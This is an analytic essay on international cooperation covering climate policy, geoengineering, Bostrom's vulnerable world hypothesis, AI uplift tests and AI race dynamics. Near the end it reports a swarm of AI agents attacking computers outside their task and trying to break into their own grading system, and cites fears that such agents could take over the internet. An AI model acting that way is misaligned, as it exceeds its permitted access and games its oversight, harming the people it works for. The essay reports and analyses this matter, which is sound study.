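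Total greenhouse gas emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest annual assessment, whose summary is reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. The UN agency has given up on keeping warming below 1.5°C throughout the century, the more ambitious of the two Paris goals. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require emissions to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

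The agency expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if governments continue their present policies, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports, and 2.6°C if they also keep their latest pledges. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group, projects 2.7°C and 2.6°C for the same two cases. It projects 2.1°C if countries also meet their binding long-term targets, and 1.9°C if they do everything they have announced. All these projections depend on guesses about policy many decades away, and the uncertainty is wide, with the group's range for current policies running from 2.2 to 3.4°C.

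The small gap between 2.7 and 2.6°C means that governments have promised little more for 2030 and 2035 than they were already going to do. Barrett's theory predicts this result for a treaty that nearly every country has joined.

### What cheap panels do not reach

Cheap solar power competes more easily with new coal plants than with old ones. Suppose a new solar farm can sell power at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, a new coal plant would need 7, and an existing coal plant spends 3 on fuel and upkeep. An investor will build the solar farm instead of the new coal plant, but the owner of the old plant will keep running it because its construction cost is already spent. Most coal plants in Asia are less than 20 years old and could run for decades more. Many are also paid under contract whether or not anyone needs their power.

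Other industries burn fossil fuels for reasons that cheap electricity only partly removes. Steelmakers use coal both to heat iron ore and to strip the oxygen from it. Hydrogen made with solar power can strip the oxygen instead, but the steel currently costs more and is no better for the buyer. Cement is a harder problem because its carbon dioxide comes mostly from the limestone itself, which loses 44 percent of its weight as carbon dioxide when it is heated to make lime, whatever the source of the heat. Steel and cement each produce roughly 7 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. Long flights are difficult to electrify because jet fuel holds almost 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a good battery.

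Removing carbon dioxide from the air is the purest case of a global public good, since the operator has nothing to sell except the benefit to everyone. The UN agency's best scenario requires removing about 320 billion tonnes this century. According to Global Carbon Budget, all methods other than tree planting and similar conventional means currently offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions. At 38.2 billion tonnes a year, half an hour of emissions is about 2.2 million tonnes. To remove the 320 billion tonnes by 2100, these newer methods alone would need to average more than 4 billion tonnes a year, about two thousand times as much as now.

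Although cheap panels have largely removed the free-rider problem from new power stations, it remains in full for industries where the clean product costs more and works no better. Research could change this, as it did for panels, but somebody has to pay for the expensive early years, as German households did for solar.

Governments are also slowing the spread of solar panels. The United States has taxed Chinese panels since 2012. After Chinese firms moved production to Southeast Asia, it extended the duties to four countries there in 2025, at rates of up to 3,521 percent for some Cambodian companies. That year, American buyers paid two to three times the world price. India charges a tariff of about 40 percent on imported panels. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimated that open trade had saved solar installers in the United States, Germany and China $67 billion between 2008 and 2020,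 and that switching to national supply chains would make panels 20 to 25 percent more expensive by 2030.

The damage from tariffs is limited because modules are now a small part of the cost of a solar farm. A large American solar farm costs a little over $1 per watt, so paying 28 cents per watt for modules instead of 10 raises the total by less than a fifth. Supporters of tariffs also have serious arguments. China subsidized its manufacturers, human rights groups have linked part of its silicon industry to forced labour in Xinjiang, and a country that buys all its panels from one rival gives that rival leverage. However, installed panels keep working if the supplier cuts off trade, while a gas power station needs a constant supply of fuel.

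### The Paris Agreement after the American withdrawal

The Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto's negotiated limits with pledges. Each country sets its own pledge, is supposed to strengthen it every five years, and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement's goal is to hold warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States is also due to leave the underlying 1992 climate convention in 2027. The agreement still has 194 parties, and no other country has left. The states outside it are now Iran, Libya, Yemen and the United States.

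*U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that the UN agency's estimate of warming under current pledges rose by 0.3°C in a year, and that the loss of the American pledge explains about half of the rise. Climate Action Tracker, which also counts long-term targets, estimates that removing the American pledges adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C. Both figures measure the loss of a promise that the United States might not have kept. Changes in actual policy, including the end of support for wind and solar power, will add about 0.9 billion tonnes to American emissions by 2030, as much as Japan emits in a year. Harlan notes that American emissions should still fall, though more slowly, even with new demand from data centres.

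The other members agreed on little at COP31, the annual climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The main text needed every party's consent and failed. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing aid. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out over a phrase when many poorer countries would have accepted the text. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) traces the deadlock to an earlier point, when a small group blocked any wording on fossil fuels.

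The climate talks require consensus, which made it easy for whoever was at fault to block an agreement. A handful of oil exporters can stop a decision that every other country supports, whereas members of the ozone treaty can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote. The failure to agree has strengthened calls to change the consensus rule, but changing it would itself require consensus.

Smaller groups have gone ahead. About 80 countries at Antalya backed a target for electricity to meet 35 percent of people's and businesses' energy use by 2035, which suits countries that can now make electricity cheaply. The European Union has also begun charging importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge works somewhat like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, and it covers some of the industries that cheap solar power reaches least. But the ozone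 treaty's members agreed on their restrictions together and had a fund to help poorer countries comply. Developing countries object that the European charge was imposed unilaterally.

### How much credit does each deserve?

When governments met in Paris in 2015, Climate Action Tracker expected about 3.6°C of warming under the policies of the time and 2.7°C if countries kept their first pledges. It now expects 2.7°C under current policies, so policies and markets have roughly caught up with the 2015 pledges.

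Both technology and the treaty can be credited with that improvement. The UN agency's 2025 assessment credited the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and in spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), but it did not estimate how much of the fall was due to each. There may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that cheap solar power alone would have lowered expected warming by 0.4°C, the treaty alone by 0.1°C, and the two together by 0.9°C. Then 0.4°C of the improvement would come from the combination, and any division of that 0.4°C between the two would be arbitrary.

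The timing suggests that technology and national policy improved the climate outlook more than the Paris Agreement did. Solar panel prices fell most steeply before the agreement, countries pledged little beyond their existing plans, and solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. Still, investors may have taken the treaty as a sign that most governments were moving in the same direction, and that effect would be hard to see in the data. Falling prices alone have also not been enough to keep the outlook improving, since Climate Action Tracker's projections have hardly improved since 2021, although panels became much cheaper in those years.

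### Cooling the planet with particles

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines blew about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas turned into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which spread around the world and reflected a little sunlight back into space. The Earth cooled by about half a degree for a year or so, until the droplets fell out of the stratosphere.

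Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another reflective material at a height of about 20 kilometres, all year round, to replace what falls. Ordinary jets can't carry heavy loads that high, so the programme would need a new aircraft, but designing one would take no scientific breakthrough. Smith and Wagner (2018) estimated that developing the aircraft would cost about $3.5 billion and that the first 15 years of a gradually growing programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year. Smith (2020) estimated that a large programme would cost around $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. About 20 countries each spend more than that on their armed forces.

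The cooling would not undo climate change. Carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic. Sunlight and greenhouse gases also affect rainfall differently, so rainfall patterns would still be different even if the average temperature returned to its old level. Sulphuric acid droplets would help the chlorine still in the stratosphere to destroy ozone, much as cloud particles do over Antarctica. The effects would also depend on where the aircraft flew. Haywood and colleagues (2013) found that severe droughts in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had followed large eruptions that put particles mainly into the northern hemisphere. A country that suffered a drought after the flights began would blame them, and nobody could quickly prove it wrong.

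### The free driver

Geoengineering is so cheap that a country may do too much of it. This is the reverse of the usual free-rider problem, in which countries do too little. The economist Martin Weitzman called it the free-driver problem. Any capable country can add cooling and no country can easily undo it, so the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone.

Suppose there are three states. A is cold and wants no cooling, B wants 0.6°C, and C, which is hot and low-lying, wants 1.5°C. Each state's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, and the flights cost almost nothing.

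| Arrangement | Cooling (°C) | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cools | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 2.25 | 2.61 |
| C acts alone | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0 | 3.06 |
| Majority vote | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| Lowest total loss | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.14 |

If B acts first and cools by 0.6°C, C adds another 0.9°C. The three states together end up worse off than if the technology didn't exist, although moderate cooling would have more than halved their losses. As in a single best effort, one state has both the means and a reason to act, but here the other two need it to hold back.

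A, B and C could in principle strike a bargain. If C stopped at 0.7°C, it would lose 0.64, but A and B would together save 2.56, so they could compensate C and still be better off. But paying for restraint also rewards any state that exaggerates how much cooling it wants.

Weitzman (2015) proposed a vote instead, with the required majority depending on whether too much or too little cooling does more harm. If a degree too much harms a state three times as much as a degree too little, more cooling is worthwhile only when those in favour outnumber those against by more than three to one, so the rule should require a three-quarters majority. But C would have to obey the vote when it lost, and Weitzman's rule includes no way to enforce this.

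Other researchers doubt that a state could act alone. The flights would have to continue for decades, visible to satellites, and a great power that objected could impose sanctions, threaten the airfields or release a warming gas to cancel the effect. A poor, hot country could hardly resist this pressure. Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira (2013) thought it more likely that a small coalition would form, strong enough to act but with a reason to exclude others, since every new member would want a say over the temperature. That seems a more plausible danger than a single rogue state, and the excluded countries would still live with a climate that others had chosen.

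### If the flights stop

The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide remains. If a programme had been offsetting 1°C of warming and then stopped, most of that warming would return within a decade or so, several times faster than the world is warming now. Plants, animals and farmers would have far less time to adapt than if nobody had cooled the planet. A war, an economic collapse or a change of government could stop the programme, and would also leave people less able to cope with the warming that followed.

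Parker and Irvine (2018) think this termination shock is less likely than it sounds. The cooling would fade over months, the aircraft are cheap, and many countries would have a strong interest in resuming the flights, so several could keep a spare fleet. This argument works for an accident or a single attack, but it is weaker for a catastrophe that disables all the capable countries at once, or for a dispute in which some of them want the flights to end.

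Both sides accept that a cooling programme would have to continue until somebody had removed enough carbon dioxide, or wind down very slowly. A government could start it without a treaty, but would rely on other governments and its own successors to tolerate and maintain it for generations.

### Research or a ban

No government is cooling the planet, but research is moving from computer models towards experiments. Harvard University abandoned a small planned balloon test in 2024 after years of opposition. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to 21 projects on cooling the climate, a few of which include small outdoor trials. In October 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million from investors. It planned tests inside a high-flying aircraft from as early as April 2026 and said it would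 deploy the particles only for governments. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, had already released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the government's permission, and Mexico announced a ban in response in 2023. Florida outlawed the practice in 2025, partly because of public fears about aircraft trails.

Supporters of research argue that as the planet warms, some government will be tempted to cool it whether or not scientists have studied the risks. Warming can no longer be kept below 1.5°C in the coming decades. A temporary programme that lowered peak warming by a few tenths of a degree could save many lives, but nobody can tell without measurements whether it would do more good than harm. In 2021 the American National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on research over five years, under public oversight and with the option to stop. Public research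 would also reduce the role of companies whose investors profit only if someone buys the product.

Biermann and colleagues (2022) call for an international non-use agreement instead. Governments would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or deploy it, and to oppose it as a policy option in international bodies. Biermann and colleagues argue that scientists can't learn the most important risks from small trials, that the prospect of cheap cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that no existing institution could control the temperature fairly. African environment ministers have supported such an agreement. A 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention already discourages large experiments, but it is not binding and the United States has never joined the convention.

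In the three-state example, a ban that everyone kept would give a total loss of 2.61, which is better than letting C act alone (3.06) but much worse than an agreed amount of cooling (about 1.1). People who think rival states could agree on a temperature and stick to it for a century should therefore want the research, while those who doubt it have reason to prefer the ban. The ban would be fairly easy to verify, since nobody could hide a fleet spraying millions of tonnes a year. But C loses most from the ban and so has the least reason to sign it, and a few more degrees of heat could put many countries in C's position.

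## Bostrom's argument that some inventions cannot be survived without global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered inventions that would give one country, or even one person, the power to wreck civilization. He argued that the world could survive some of them only with much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. This is a version of the claim that cooperation must come first, limited to inventions that may not exist.

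### The argument in four premises

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His argument has four premises:

1. People will go on inventing, and they cannot un-invent what they have found.
2. At least one possible invention would let a few people or a single state devastate civilization, or would tempt so many people into small harms that the total was devastating.
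3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". Police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.
4. In that condition, people or governments would almost certainly use the invention destructively.

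If all four are true, continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world first leaves the semi-anarchic condition. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether a black ball exists, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that none does.

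### Four kinds of black ball

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a case he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long, because warning his colleagues would have spread the idea and others would have found it anyway. No government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries.

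Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8,200. If all of them tried and police stopped 99 percent, about 82 would still succeed. Stopping 99.99 percent would still leave a 56 percent chance that at least one succeeded, and a single success might kill billions if the weapon were an engineered disease.

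The second kind, "safe first strike", involves only powerful states. Suppose a new technology made missile submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that attacked first would survive almost unharmed, so the temptation to strike first in a crisis would be much stronger than in the Cold War. Bostrom notes that better sensors, drones and AI already threaten the deterrents of states with small arsenals.

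In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3. No single driver or factory could do that much damage, but many people would still gain from burning fuel. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would take up a harmful habit to save less than 1 percent of their income.

The last kind is an accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations could be wrong. Scientists predicted that the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, whose fallout reached the Japanese fishing boat, would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Global governance would offer little protection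 against such an accident, since governments acting together would also have approved the experiment.

### How this goes beyond Einstein

Einstein's case for world government rested on one weapon that already existed and that only governments could build, so his supranational authority had to control governments. In the easy-nukes case, an authority would also have to make sure every state watched its own citizens closely enough, because one lax state could let the disaster happen.

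Einstein took comfort in the police keeping violence rare in a city. But even rare violence would be too much if each murderer could destroy the city. Deterrence would not help either, because it works only on people who want to survive.

Bostrom also expects much less from experience than Einstein, who thought in 1922 that calamities would eventually teach people to build the organizations they needed. Bostrom points out that governments can take decades to agree even when the danger is obvious, as with nuclear weapons, while somebody could use a black ball within days of its discovery. In that case, the institutions would have to exist before anyone knew which technology they needed to control.

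### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is hard to dispute, although the word "un-invent" sometimes overstates the difficulty of giving up a technology. People still know how to make CFCs, yet governments have almost ended their production. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, but he favours abandoning a few dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply.

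The urn metaphor implies that nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that technologies depend on one another in ways that researchers can study. He proposes mapping these connections to find the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. He argues that a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every detail of every part. Bostrom had already conceded some of this, suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours and strings that tie them together. A map would be most useful for weapons that need a long series of earlier inventions and less useful for surprises like the lithium, but it could also guide anyone looking for a black ball.

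Nobody has direct evidence for the second premise, and no run of harmless inventions could refute it, since the next one might be the exception. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

The third premise fits the history of weapons better than the history of other problems. States eradicated smallpox and protected the ozone layer without a higher authority, and Bostrom acknowledges the ozone treaty in a footnote. But his premise is that states lack a reliable way to cooperate, especially where national security is at stake, and the failure of the Baruch Plan and the end of New START are good evidence for that.

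The fourth premise is less secure for states. The United States never used its four-year nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but this is a weak test because it feared the Soviet army. For individuals and small groups, Bostrom cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. These examples prove that such motives exist, but not that they are as common as one in a million.

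### Is destructive ability spreading?

The easy-nukes case would become more realistic if AI let untrained people do what now takes experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

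Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group tended to get further through most procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

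So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The models tested are also more than a year out of date. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists. It also provides no evidence that the few who succeeded could have made a weapon, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project.

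AI helped novices much more when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The contrast suggests that the need for manual skill still provides some protection against biological misuse by novices.

Computer attacks need no manual skill. The British government's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol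 failed every time.

The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. RAND, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, recommends that such tests include active defenders. Breaking into one company is also far from devastating civilization, so the result is evidence that a difficult skill has become easier to obtain, not that AI has produced a black ball.

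Safeguards also work only on models whose makers control access to them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on an older simulated network. If that gap holds, a company that restricts a dangerous ability gives the world some months to prepare.

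### The risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom describes what it might take to stop every easy-nukes attack. Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI would analyse the recordings as they came in. If it detected something suspicious in a recording, an officer would review it and could send the police. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. An authority above states would prevent any of them from opting out.

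A government with these powers could also detect every attempt to oppose it. Dictatorships have often ended because of revolts or pressure from freer countries. A worldwide one would have no foreign rivals, and its surveillance could prevent revolts. Bostrom accepts that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He does not try to judge whether the protection would be worth this risk.

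Bostrom offers some answers. Designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system, and could show each official only the information needed for the task. States could build the system but leave most of it switched off until a threat appeared. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent frightened governments from rushing through a more oppressive one after an attack. The first two answers depend on future rulers respecting the limits, and Bostrom himself calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

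The choice also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that global surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 percent to 1 percent, but add a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. The surveillance is worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if tyranny is twice as bad. Nobody knows the real numbers, but tyranny could be the worse outcome. A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, and the survivors might recover within a few generations, while a permanent tyranny would by definition never end.

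Ćirković argues that tyranny would also create more of the people the surveillance was meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. The idea is plausible, but a fictional character is poor evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the effect on the total risk would be small. He calculates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because devastating civilization with a new weapon might take one user or many thousands. By the same logic, doubling their number should increase the risk by a similarly small amount.

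### Developing the protection first

Better defences could make much of this surveillance unnecessary. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage, but he doubts this will ever be possible for nuclear explosions.

AI is improving both attack and defence in computer security. The AI Security Institute used leading models to search its own cloud system for flaws and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But a fix protects only those who install it. A British official quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) argued that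 attackers gain more because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness, so ordinary precautions would probably have stopped many of them.

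Because defences may not be ready in time without help, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order matters even if people eventually invent everything. For example, early detection of disease outbreaks and better air filters would do the most good if they arrived before engineered diseases became easy to make.

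Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a related approach called d/acc, which stands chiefly for "defensive acceleration". He puts more weight on building defences than on slowing other research, and he favours defences that people can use without a powerful central authority. If such defences were good enough, the world would need neither universal surveillance nor a world government.

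States need little agreement to speed up protective technologies. One rich country can pay for better vaccines or air filters and let everyone use the designs, so the invention is close to a single best effort. Slowing a dangerous technology requires mutual restraint, because a single developer who goes ahead can defeat the effort. Bostrom notes that laboratory security rules already differ between countries, so a would-be attacker can look for the country with the weakest rules. He rejects the excuse that somebody else will make the discovery anyway, since even a month's delay could matter if every month without a defence is dangerous.

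Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and that each year in between carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. The total risk over the five years is 41 percent. If one country's research brings the defence forward by three years, the risk falls to 19 percent without any treaty. To remove the remaining risk, every capable developer would have to delay the dangerous technology by two years.

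States may also disagree about which technologies are protective. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A missile shield or civil defence can alarm a rival because it weakens the rival's threat of retaliation. Nuclear powers may therefore need some agreement even for the protective half of the strategy.

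## AI development as a contest between states and companies

Frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, is partly an aggregate-effort problem. Companies and governments everywhere depend on the same internet and much of the same software, so everyone's safety depends on how carefully all the leading developers work. Each developer keeps the profit from moving fast but bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong. Frontier AI is also a mutual-restraint problem. If some systems are too dangerous to build before anyone can control them, every capable developer has to wait to build them.

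The benefits and accidents of AI both cross borders. A doctor in Kenya can use an American model or download a Chinese one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

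A developer that slows down alone quickly falls behind. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a later essay by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

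A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it has made disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

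*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

if *μ* is less than *en*. Otherwise they choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 were both completely safe, either could cut its safety by 0.01, gaining 0.01 from the better chance of winning and losing only 0.005 from the added risk. Both therefore keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With the same values, five teams would stop at *s* = 0.2, where the chance is 80 percent.

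Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

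Less enmity lowers the risk in every column, and so does having fewer teams in these examples. More knowledge raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, because a team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the leader can stay ahead only if it keeps its safety level to *Δ*/*e* or less, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. The risk also falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. For two hostile teams that know nothing, raising *μ* from 1 to 1.5 halves the risk to 25 percent.

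The model leaves out too much for these percentages to be forecasts. It has one race with one winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. It also treats precautions purely as a delay, although customers will pay for a system that reliably does what they ask. Both simplifications probably make the race look worse than it is. On the other hand, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, although a careless company in third place could also cause one in reality. The model also has no governments, and its teams can't promise to take precautions in return for a rival doing the same. It therefore shows what competitors would do without an agreement, but not whether they could reach one.

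### Who decided that it was a race?

The enmity in the formula is a belief about how bad a rival's success would be, which can change. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. A month later China's government published a plan called "AI Plus", which set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI but none for building a superintelligence, so the two governments may have been pursuing different goals.

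*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. A government that believes it is behind will cut corners, and one that believes its rival wants domination will refuse to cooperate. American politicians, for example, wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which helped to justify a real build-up. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) calls the arms race "a comfortingly familiar frame" and offers two others, the divide between rich countries and poor ones, where many people worry less about misuse of AI than about missing out on it, and the divide between governments and the companies that now do most of the leading research. Chesterman also notes that states outside the European Union have hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage, so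 belief in a race already affects policy.

International documents can have a similar effect. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that declarations by the UN and other bodies regularly describe AI as inevitable. Governments that accept this will discuss how to adapt to AI, not whether to delay parts of it.

The objection is reasonable, but more careful language would not end the competition. Companies would still compete for customers and investors even if no politician mentioned China. In the model, halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent, a large improvement that still leaves most of the danger. After several years of export bans and rival programmes, each government also has real evidence of the other's hostility, however it began.

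### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model was a test of unilateral restraint. The company had planned to start pretraining the model that month. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, so that the company could better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's lead may be only three months, so a six-week delay is a considerable sacrifice.

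Anthropic's six-week delay seems to have postponed dangerous AI capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project reports that the group's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks, so its next AI model can start later but from better methods, and its competitors did not stop.

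Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days after training it, in order to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

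The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day promise to slowing to 85 km/h.

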